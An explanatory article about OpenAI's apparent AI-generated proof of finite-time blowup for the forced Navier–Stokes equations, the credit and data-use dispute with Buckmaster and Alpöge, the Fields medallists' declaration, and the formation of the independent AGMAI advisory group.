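- −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- f is any force from outside, such as gravity.

The second line means the fluid is incompressible, so squeezing it in one direction stretches it in another. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

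A singularity, or blowup, is a moment at which some quantity in the solution becomes infinite. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen in a finite time. Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y². Then y = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9, 1,000 at t = 0.999 and undefined at t = 1. If y grew at the rate y instead, it would grow exponentially but still be finite at every moment.

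The Navier–Stokes equations contain a similar danger. If every velocity doubles, the term (u · ∇)u quadruples, while the friction term only doubles. A fast flow might therefore accelerate itself more quickly than friction can smooth it out. Mathematicians have long known that this cannot happen in two dimensions. Fefferman explains that in three dimensions they could rule it out only for a short time or for small enough starting velocities.

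### What the prize problem asks

The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, chose them "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

| | Fluid filling all of space | Fluid whose motion repeats in every direction |
|---|---|---|
| With no external force, a smooth solution always exists | A | B |
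| For some smooth starting velocity and smooth force, no smooth solution exists | C | D |

"Smooth" means the velocity and pressure can be differentiated any number of times. For A and C, the total kinetic energy must also stay below some fixed limit.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a smooth force and a flow that starts from rest and whose speed grows without bound as t approaches 1, while its energy stays bounded. Any smooth solution that starts from rest under the same force would have to match this flow up to t = 1, so it could not stay smooth at t = 1. The flow also stays within a bounded region, so OpenAI could put it in a box and repeat the box in every direction, which proves D.

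However, A and C could both be true, because A concerns a fluid with no external force, while C allows a carefully designed one. OpenAI's proof leaves A and B open. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes the versions without a force as what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem, and Scientific American reported that some mathematicians may see the proof as exploiting a loophole. But Fefferman told Quanta that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved".

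C is much harder than it may look because the force must be smooth. If any force were allowed, anyone could invent a flow that blows up, put it into the equations and read off the force needed to produce it. That force would normally become infinite along with the flow, so the singularity would have come from outside. A force that satisfies C has to stay smooth through the moment of the singularity, so the infinite terms in the equation must cancel each other almost perfectly, leaving a smooth force.

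### How the proof works

OpenAI begins the 166-page proof with a physical description of the vortex at its centre. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and escapes upwards and downwards along it. As the fluid moves inwards it spins faster, like a skater pulling in their arms. Friction carries some of this spin back out, and the construction balances that loss against the spin supplied by the inward flow.

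The core of the vortex shrinks as it speeds up. If τ is the time left before the singularity and h is a fixed number between 0 and 0.01, the core's radius is roughly proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2 − h) and its top speeds to τ^(−1/2 − h). For example, if h = 0.005 and τ falls to 1/10,000 of its earlier value, the radius falls to 1/100 of its earlier value and the height to about 1/95, while the speed rises about 105 times. The core's energy depends on its volume and the square of the speed, so it is proportional to τ^(1/2 − 3h) and falls to about 1/87 of its earlier value. The speed can therefore grow without limit while the energy in the core tends to zero.

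The difficulty is that the terms of the equation do not balance in a ring around the core, where the vortex has to join a calmer flow outside. Holding the flow together would require an external force that becomes infinite at the singularity, which C does not allow.

The proof replaces that force with ripples in the fluid. A tiny external push starts each ripple, and the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid makes it grow. The same difference gradually shortens its wavelength until friction damps the ripple out. The ripples' velocities average to zero around the ring, but the ripples still carry net momentum. If fluid moving outwards spins a little faster than average and fluid moving inwards spins a little slower, both movements transfer spin outwards, just as (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) both equal +1. OpenAI uses two families of ripples that together can supply both the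 missing spin and the missing momentum along the axis.

The vortex also has to be slightly lopsided, with a small upward bias, because in a perfectly symmetrical vortex both effects that make the ripples grow would disappear at the middle plane.

The ripples leave some errors, which the proof removes with a series of ever smaller corrections until the remaining force is smooth through t = 1. Outside the ring, the fluid circles the axis, more slowly at greater distances, and needs no force to keep moving. The proof can therefore gradually reduce the flow to zero far from the core without disturbing the singularity.

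Outside mathematicians have begun to work through the main stages of this argument in a two-part paper. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) covers the self-similar flow, and *Part II* (November 2026) covers the ripples.

Water in a pipe will not reach infinite speed, because real fluids consist of molecules and the equations stop being a good description before that point. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) adds that the theorem does not concern flow between walls. The result matters to mathematicians because it shows that Newton's law, applied to an idealized fluid, allows something as strange as infinite speed.

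### The run

After the rumours of 1 September, OpenAI tried the internal model on all six remaining Millennium problems and some others. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

OpenAI gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B, and others tried to prove C or D. The staff also set easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can blow up with no external force. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours, which surprised OpenAI.

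OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* builds a singularity in stages. It starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, localized wave. The flow amplifies the wave until the velocity changes very sharply across it. The wave then becomes part of the background that amplifies the next wave, and so on. The stages get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The waves also start so small that adding them all still gives a smooth initial flow. At the end of that time, the rate at which velocity changes from point to point becomes infinite.

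This success convinced OpenAI that Navier–Stokes was its most promising target. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution, which probably helped, since both proofs use a background flow to amplify small waves. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pick out ideas worth sharing among them. The group that solved the problem had received this kind of guidance.

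If the Euler group was among the first agents to start, only about 38 of the run's 88 hours remained for the main attempt on Navier–Stokes after the group succeeded. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that OpenAI made the code public, so anyone can repeat the check.

| | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
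|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Tokens written | about 130 billion | about 300 billion |

The Navier–Stokes agents sent an average of one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so most of their effort went into their own work. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million at that price, but OpenAI has not disclosed what the internal model costs to run.

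The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and noted that the paper names OpenAI as its author while acknowledging mathematicians and AI models.

### The work it built on

The idea of approaching the problem through an external force belongs largely to Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, of CUNEF University. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* contrasts their approach with that of most researchers, who were using computers to simulate a likely blowup and then proving that the numerical errors were too small to matter. That method had produced a singularity in the Euler equations, but only for a fluid inside a cylinder, where the wall could be partly responsible.

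Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers. They built a solution from an infinite sequence of layers, none of which formed a singularity by itself or needed more than a smooth force. Together the layers formed a singularity, but the sum of their forces was no longer smooth. By 2023, the pair had used this method to construct a solution that blows up for a version of the Euler equations. To win the prize, somebody would have had to do the same for Navier–Stokes with a force that stayed smooth.

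Fefferman called the two men the heroes of the story. OpenAI's Euler paper cites several of their papers and acknowledges that they also used one layer to amplify a smaller one. The company's Navier–Stokes paper does not mention them in its review of previous work, although it takes the forced route they opened. The vortex and ripples differ a good deal from an infinite cascade of layers, but the omission is still strange, because papers normally credit whoever first showed that an approach was worth trying.

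### The dispute

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who had quickly reproduced five of OpenAI's August results, had spent almost a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. Buckmaster described this as a personal collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and progress was slow for most of the year. On 15 August they found singularities with a smooth force for both the Euler equations and the related Boussinesq equations. They had a Lean proof of the Euler result by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version of the AI's argument "the most horrendous I have ever read", and they planned to spend some weeks making it readable.

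News of Alpöge and Buckmaster's progress spread before they had finished. By the time it reached OpenAI, it had become the rumour about two Millennium problems. OpenAI says it realized only later that the rumour was about them. On 6 September, after the Lean check, OpenAI contacted them because it believed they too had solved Navier–Stokes. It then learned that they had solved the forced Euler problem.

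The two sides give different accounts of the conversations that followed. OpenAI says it offered to release the results at the same time and to recognize the pair's priority in a joint announcement. According to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, Buckmaster said he received two proposals. Under the first, he and Alpöge could publish their own result, and OpenAI would publish the Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster could write a paper on the Navier–Stokes result, crediting OpenAI's model, without Alpöge as a co-author.

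Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, wanted Alpöge removed because he worked for Anthropic. When Buckmaster threatened to make the conversations public, Bubeck allegedly replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" OpenAI's post addresses neither allegation. Buckmaster turned down both proposals.

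He had also asked OpenAI when it sent its first prompt. He said he did not get a direct answer for some time, but that everyone eventually agreed OpenAI had sent the prompt after information about his work reached the company. OpenAI's public account confirms this order of events. He asked whether the model had access to the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He said he got no answer when he asked again about training.

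Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster released his and Alpöge's results with a statement about what had happened. He apologized for the quality of the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop", and said outside pressure had forced them to publish early. OpenAI announced its own result about 12 hours later. The Next Web noted that OpenAI described its proof on a call with reporters before publishing it, while Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers already came with Lean code.

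The published results do not duplicate each other. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), a paper on flow through porous material, distinguishes the two Euler theorems by whether an external force acts on the fluid. For a fluid that fills all of space and starts out smooth, the position after 8 September was as follows:

| | Blowup with a smooth force | Blowup with no force |
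|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI | Open |

A force of zero is a smooth force, so OpenAI's Euler theorem is stronger in that respect. But Alpöge and Buckmaster had found theirs more than two weeks earlier, and OpenAI recognizes their priority. Alpöge and Buckmaster also believe they have a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction. They held it back because they had not finished checking it, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

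### Did OpenAI use their work?

Buckmaster stressed that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data. The use of a force made him suspicious because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route. According to Live Science, he called the word "forced" "a bright red flag".

OpenAI's account offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that a system with 10,000 agents could have found the forced route without any private information. Statements C and D are in the official description of the problem, and OpenAI gave each version of the problem to at least one group of agents. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their ideas years earlier.

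Bubeck denied that his team had given its models the pair's prompts or proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that he called the two Euler proofs totally different but said the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared different. These remarks are easier to reconcile if Bubeck meant the general strategy of using a smooth force and Altman meant the details of the constructions.

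OpenAI was less definite about training data. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. De-identification removes names and other details that would reveal the user, but not the mathematics, so it offers little reassurance to somebody worried about losing an idea.

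Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer reply, that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training. Those two months include the breakthrough of 15 August. If both statements are accurate, any data that contributed must have been older, from the period when the pair were making slow progress. The model therefore probably didn't learn the crucial step from them. It could still have learned something about the general approach, and only OpenAI has the records needed to settle the question.

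The case matters to other users because people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out if they don't want OpenAI to train on their data. OpenAI says it does not train on enterprise customers' data by default. Willison complained that AI companies do not explain what using data to "improve" a model involves. He also asked whether a rumour of a solution might now prompt a company to spend millions of dollars getting there first. A rumour clearly did prompt OpenAI to do so in this case, whatever happened to the Codex data. Altman acknowledged that his company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too".

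### The credit and the prize

Nobody disputes that OpenAI was first to publish a proof of C and D, but people still disagree about how much credit others deserve. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa most clearly deserve credit, because they developed the general approach in public. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice to finish the job themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

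The pair's method has meanwhile led to further results. Alpöge and Buckmaster had shown that flow through porous material, among other systems, can blow up under a smooth force, and the October paper on the IPM equation obtained a singularity in it with no force. Nobody has yet done this for Navier–Stokes. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) specifies a computer search along one possible route but does not carry it out. It isn't clear that OpenAI's construction will help, since it uses the external force to start the ripples on which the rest depends.

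OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the $1 million prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), nobody applies for the prize, and the institute does not accept solutions sent to it directly. A solution must first appear in a refereed journal, or in another outlet that the institute approves on expert advice. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must come to accept the proof, before the institute decides whether to appoint a committee to examine it. Even if the two years had begun on 8 September 2026, the prize could not be awarded before September 2028.

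The rules could also give Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa a share. The institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it can name the people who published them in the citation or include them in the award. Alpöge and Buckmaster published their papers hours before OpenAI did, but they would have a weaker claim under this rule unless evidence emerged that OpenAI's proof depended on their work. If the institute cannot settle the attribution, it can decline to award the prize. The rules date from 2018 and do not mention AI.

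On 10 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Equation* page still labelled the problem "Unsolved". The next day, when the Fields medallists published their declaration, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem "has apparently been settled". By November, the institute's list of problems showed Navier–Stokes as "Active", according to *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (2026), from the Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞.

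A Lean proof will not shorten the wait for the Millennium Prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged that formal verification was much less developed when it wrote the rules, but it stood by their principles, which require both a correct proof and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding it. The institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years after Grigori Perelman began posting his proof online.

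## Why did OpenAI seek outside advice?

By mid-September OpenAI had solved a Millennium problem, was in a public dispute over credit and had many more unpublished proofs. It approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. OpenAI said it did this because its model was progressing so quickly. Martin Hairer, who joined the resulting group, said the move was prompted by a declaration in which he and 24 other Fields medallists accused AI companies of harming mathematics. Others saw it as an attempt to repair the company's reputation.

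### OpenAI's stated reasons

In its post of 21 September, OpenAI said the surprising pace of the results had led it to discuss how to inform and prepare the field. It added that new mathematics can have many applications, so responsible deployment was important outside mathematics too.

The pace of the results was a difficulty. OpenAI had published ten on 1 August and had more than 100 seven weeks later. In May, in August and on 8 September, it had released its proofs when it announced the results. It had also been able to choose what to announce, and it called the August results "a selection", which left out the failures that Noam Brown had acknowledged. Within days, even those ten papers drew complaints about missing credit. More than 100 results across most of mathematics would need specialists in many more fields, probably including some in which OpenAI employed nobody.

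The argument about applications is reasonable, but it is a weaker explanation for the group. Some encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, for example, rely on lattice problems being hard, so if a model found a fast way to solve them, publishing the method could help attackers. AGMAI, however, describes its purpose as advising companies on their dealings with mathematical research and mathematicians, so a company worried mainly about encryption would have needed a different group.

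According to Сизов, OpenAI wanted the group to connect it with mathematicians and the public, and to give mathematicians a say in how the company proceeded. Mathematicians had no say in the pace of OpenAI's internal research, although that pace was the company's main reason for seeking advice. OpenAI had already decided to keep producing results and was asking how to tell mathematicians about them.

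### What OpenAI had promised in August

In a section of the August post headed "Responsibility to the mathematical community", OpenAI wrote that AI systems capable of research raise questions "that cannot be answered by a technology company alone". OpenAI had therefore accepted the case for outside advice seven weeks before it announced the group, but the post did not propose a way to get it.

OpenAI did make two commitments. It took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, and it said that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, meaning that nobody should claim human authorship of an AI-generated proof. The second commitment did not address the critics' complaint, which was that OpenAI had failed to cite the mathematicians whose ideas the model had used. A spokesperson then told Scientific American that OpenAI was meeting the standards generally expected of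 human mathematicians. This was a much broader commitment, because those standards include citing earlier work. About five weeks later, OpenAI left Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa out of the Navier–Stokes paper's review of previous research.

OpenAI also hoped that mathematicians would engage with the results, put them in context and develop the ideas. It was offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, which could help, but somebody still had to do the work. In *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, critics of an event at Caltech complained that mathematicians have to check, explain and sometimes discredit AI companies' results without pay or recognition. The event, planned for 30 October, encouraged people to solve open research problems by prompting AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in credits.

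### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Terence Tao (2026) reproduced the text under the same title and explained that it had grown out of a week of discussions among the signatories. The statement criticises AI companies in general and does not mention OpenAI or Navier–Stokes by name.

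The medallists compare famous problems to landmarks and lighthouses. They argue that solving one used to be a sure sign that somebody had found new insights and methods. Other mathematicians then discussed the proof, gave talks about it and simplified it, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists therefore regard a solution as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

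The number of solved problems is a useful measure of mathematical progress only as long as solving them also brings understanding. If a model can produce proofs that nobody understands, the number can rise without any gain in understanding. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. The medallists make the same objection to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark, though they don't use the term. They fear that mass-producing answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

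The companies also use solved problems as a proxy, but for intelligence. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said some of them had chosen mathematics as a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). To demonstrate intelligence, a solution only has to be correct and the problem hard. A clear explanation and complete references add little to the demonstration, though they are what other mathematicians need most. A company could therefore value a proof highly and still neglect the paper, which explains the supposed misalignment better than the declaration does.

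The medallists also object to rushed announcements, which leave no time to write up a proof properly, identify its new methods or cite the work it uses. Poor citation raises questions of plagiarism and is unfair to the people whose work was used. It also makes the proof harder to understand, because readers can't trace an idea back to the paper that first explained it.

Finally, the medallists note that supervisors often choose a problem mainly for the skills a student will gain by working on it. Mathematicians also pass ideas on through talks and private discussions, and the medallists argue that ideas from an AI would never become "fully alive" unless people were willing to share them in the same way.

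Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example of how much a problem can teach somebody who fails to solve it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
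| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

He discovered that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you end up with n! repeated forever. For cubes this is 3! = 6. The discovery did not help him prove the theorem, but when he later studied the subject at school, he understood it much better.

The story supports the medallists' point about learning but weakens their point about AI. Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers still learned from the problem because he didn't know it had been solved. Students can learn from a problem that somebody has already solved. The difficulty is greater for doctoral students, who need a new result.

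OpenAI's August post lists five papers that built on the May disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. One disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which says roughly that any finite set of numbers has either many different sums or many different products. So an AI-generated solution can lead to new ideas very quickly. But nine mathematicians had first rewritten the May proof in a simpler form and traced its ideas to earlier papers, and it is hard to see how they could have done this for hundreds of results at once.

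The medallists thought AI could improve and speed up real mathematical work, but they called on mathematicians, companies and society to deal with the problems urgently. They made no specific demands, such as a minimum delay between a solution and its announcement, so OpenAI could not simply comply with the declaration. To satisfy the signatories, it would have to ask mathematicians what they wanted.

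The website invited others to sign. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that it listed more than 7,200 signatories by 16 September. Hairer put the number at nearly 8,000 on 22 September, so most of the support came in the first five days, before OpenAI announced its 100 further results.

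### How it relates to the Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had already published a joint statement in June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which calls for action on the challenges that AI poses to mathematical research. *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* recounts that a working group prepared it after a conference at Leiden University in the Netherlands. The declaration appeared two weeks after OpenAI's unit-distance result, but the group had started work on it long before that.

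| | Leiden Declaration | Fields medallists' declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2 June 2026 | 11 September 2026 |
| Prepared by | 16 researchers | 25 Fields medallists |
| Time taken | Eight months | About a week |
| Institutional support | International Mathematical Union | None at publication |
| Specific recommendations | Many | None |

Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists eleven of the Leiden recommendations for individual researchers. They include disclosing the use of AI tools, taking responsibility for correctness, putting effort into attribution, choosing tools carefully and affirming "the humanity of authorship". OpenAI expressed deep respect for the Leiden signatories in August, but its practice of naming itself as the author of its papers fits badly with the recommendation on authorship.

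The two declarations complement each other. The Leiden group gave researchers practical advice, while the medallists focused on what companies were doing and why it mattered. Tao regretted that the medallists lacked time to consult as widely as the Leiden group, but said they had thought the situation was too urgent to wait.

### Replies to the medallists

Gowers agreed with much of the declaration, including that mathematics was facing a crisis. His main reason for not signing was that he disagreed that understanding is the primary goal and problem-solving only a means to it. In his view, mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems mainly in order to understand to those, like himself, who seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians that their temperament was wrong.

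This is a good objection to the declaration's account of mathematics, but it is only a limited defense of the companies. Mathematicians who love solving problems usually want to solve them themselves, so they may lose even more when a model does it first. The objection also doesn't excuse poor citations or rushed papers. Gowers suspected that most signatories worried more about the understanding mathematicians share as a community than about what each of them understands individually.

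Gowers also disclosed that he had contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, early access to some models and free use of its Pro models, but that the company had never paid him. His group in Cambridge had been studying how people prove theorems in order to make computers do the same. Language models had succeeded without the insights the group was seeking. This removed one of the main motivations for its work, so he had little personal reason to welcome the models' success.

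Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed more strongly. He accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, changes over time. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and later to proofs that needed a computer. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is thousands of pages long, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand. Nguyen therefore saw machine-generated, computer-checked proofs as one more useful tool.

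He compared the change to one in navigation. Finding longitude was once a major scientific challenge, but satellite positioning now gives anyone their location, and nobody regrets it. He thought that if famous problems turned out to be easy for a machine, that would itself be a discovery.

Nguyen is right that mathematicians can make good use of a theorem without understanding its proof. The comparison with navigation is weaker, because a sailor needs only the position, while many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. The classification also differs from a new AI proof in an important way, because people wrote its parts and at least one person had understood each of them. Mathematicians may still have to do that work for an AI proof. Nguyen expected that it might take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret such proofs, and thought this could be useful because it would force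 them to decide what was worth understanding. The Mathathon letter's argument presumably also raises the question of who would pay for this work.

Other critics thought the medallists had been too easy on their own profession. Doğan was not surprised that corporations and mathematicians had different goals, and pointed out that universities have long judged researchers by how many papers they publish. Doğan argued that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Lior Pachter (2026) accepted the criticism of AI companies but denied that mathematicians had nurtured students and ideas with the care the declaration described. Pachter also found it ironic that the medallists complained about rushing in a statement they had rushed out themselves.

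These criticisms call for changes within mathematics, whatever OpenAI does. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposed giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have traditionally earned. If explanations could lead to a job, more people might be willing to work on the proofs that AI companies produce.

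### Why did OpenAI act in September?

The best direct evidence comes from Hairer, who wrote on 22 September that the "original impetus" for AGMAI was OpenAI's response to the declaration. The dates fit, since OpenAI and AGMAI announced the group only ten days after the declaration appeared. Hairer had signed the declaration and belonged to the group, so he was in a good position to know. But he also wrote that OpenAI had not initially contacted all nine members, and he did not say whether he was one of those it had, so he may have learned the company's reasons from colleagues. The group's announcement does not mention the declaration as a cause.

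When OpenAI responded to the earlier Leiden Declaration in August, it expressed respect for the signatories but proposed no advisory body. After the medallists' declaration, it sought one within days. Perhaps 25 famous names and thousands of signatures were harder to ignore than detailed recommendations. But in the meantime OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, become involved in a dispute and accumulated many new results, so the different responses don't show that the medallists' declaration alone prompted the change.

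OpenAI's reputation among mathematicians had suffered. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for the company earlier in the year. According to Joseph Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, Tao called the video "that infamous advertisement" on 9 September and wrote that the situation had become much worse. That same week, concerned mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been preparing since before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Reece, an outside observer, thought OpenAI had realized that the controversy was overshadowing its achievement.

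OpenAI could also have gotten advice on ordinary academic standards without a public group. Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, pointed out that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet those standards. OpenAI already employed mathematicians, and the complaints in August had shown it what could go wrong with citations, so it probably did not need nine eminent advisers to learn that it should credit earlier work. A public group could also improve the company's image in a way that private consultants could not.

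However, a wish to improve its image does not fully explain why OpenAI accepted an independent group. The company had approached mathematicians about an external advisory board, and agreed when the mathematicians decided to form an independent group that would publish its recommendations. This allowed prominent critics to embarrass OpenAI publicly if it ignored them. But independence would also make any praise from the group more valuable, so the company may have thought the risk worth taking. Hairer expected AI companies to try to spin whatever the group said, and described OpenAI's effort to engage as "belated and minimal".

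Hiring someone who knew the rules would not have helped OpenAI either, because mathematicians had no established way to release more than 100 major results at once, from a single source, with no human author who had worked out the arguments. Even AGMAI had no ready answer. OpenAI then waited until a week after the recommendations appeared to release the results, even though a competitor might have published some of them first. It would have had little reason to wait if it had wanted only publicity.

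Most likely, the declaration, coming straight after the Navier–Stokes dispute, prompted OpenAI to seek advice when it did, and the unpublished results gave it something real to ask about. The early messages between OpenAI and the first members could show how much each reason mattered, but neither side has published them. One of the nine members described the group's creation as confusing, according to Сизов's summary of a report in The Verge.

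## Who is in the advisory group, and what can it do?

AGMAI consists of nine senior academics who advise AI companies without pay. OpenAI had proposed an advisory board of its own, but the mathematicians it approached declined and set up an independent group. Its members can criticize OpenAI in public, but OpenAI does not have to follow their advice.

### How the group began

In September, OpenAI approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board. A company normally chooses such a board's members, sets its questions and decides whether anyone else sees the answers. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the mathematicians decided, in agreement with OpenAI, to create an independent group and invite others to join. In a blunter account based on an interview with Melanie Matchett Wood, The Harvard Crimson reported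 that the mathematicians declined OpenAI's board and organized independently. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have agreed to the independent group after the mathematicians refused its first proposal.

Wood thought an independent group could serve mathematicians' needs much better. The members also wanted no special relationship with OpenAI, so they could give any other company the same advice.

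Some news reports nevertheless gave the impression that OpenAI had formed the group. Europa Press' *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026), for example, opens with OpenAI announcing that the group was formed because of the progress of the company's model. It does not mention that the mathematicians had rejected a company board. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI used the group's name as the title of its own post on 21 September. AGMAI announced itself the same day in a guest post on the blog of Terence Tao, who is not a member.

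OpenAI had some indirect influence on the membership, because it chose whom to approach first, and those people invited the rest. AGMAI has not said who those first people were or how many there were. OpenAI's influence was slight if it approached two of the nine members, but if it approached seven, the group would be much like the board the company originally had in mind, though under different rules.

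### The nine members

| Member | Main field | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| François Charles | Algebraic geometry and number theory | École normale supérieure, Paris |
| Camillo De Lellis | Partial differential equations and geometric analysis | Institute for Advanced Study; Gran Sasso Science Institute, Italy |
| Timothy Gowers | Combinatorics and functional analysis | Collège de France; Cambridge |
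| Martin Hairer | Probability and stochastic partial differential equations | EPFL, Lausanne; Imperial College London |
| Nikhil Srivastava | Theoretical computer science and linear algebra | Berkeley; Simons Institute |
| Ulrike Tillmann | Topology | Oxford; Isaac Newton Institute, Cambridge |
| Ravi Vakil | Algebraic geometry | Stanford |
| Edward Witten | Mathematical physics, especially string theory | Institute for Advanced Study |
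| Melanie Matchett Wood | Number theory | Harvard |

Witten won a Fields Medal in 1990, Gowers in 1998 and Hairer in 2014. Vakil is president of the American Mathematical Society, and Tillmann is a former president of the London Mathematical Society. AGMAI lists them only with their universities and institutes.

Several members already knew the technology or the recent disputes well. Hairer and Srivastava were among the organizers of First Proof, the test that led OpenAI to withdraw one of its claimed solutions in February. Gowers helped to check the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. De Lellis has published papers on the equations of fluid motion with Tristan Buckmaster, who is in dispute with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes result. This experience makes the group better qualified to advise on releasing results, but it also means that some members have worked closely with people on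 one side or the other of these disputes.

Gowers has the best-documented links to OpenAI, which he disclosed four days before the group's announcement. He had early access to some of OpenAI's models, usually only a few days before their release.

Hairer signed the Fields medallists' declaration and is on the list of 25 original signatories that Tao published. One press report wrongly named De Lellis as the only member of the group who had signed. De Lellis has not won a Fields Medal, so he could not have been one of the 25, but he could have signed later, as thousands of other people did. Witten was eligible but is not on the original list. By 23 September Europa Press was giving the number of medallists who had signed as 27, so two more may have signed, but the report does not name them.

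Gowers had declined to sign, and had earlier responded to the Leiden Declaration with a blog post instead of a signature. When he explained his latest refusal, he stressed that he was not joining an opposing camp and worried that mathematicians might become bitterly divided. The group includes both a signatory and a prominent non-signatory, so it should be harder for a company to dismiss the group's advice as the opinion of one faction.

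### Terms

The Institute for Advanced Study hosts the group and gives it technical support. According to Hairer, this support had so far mainly been help with IT, legal matters and communications. De Lellis and Witten work at the Institute. Only the nine members take part in the group's conversations, so OpenAI has no representative in them.

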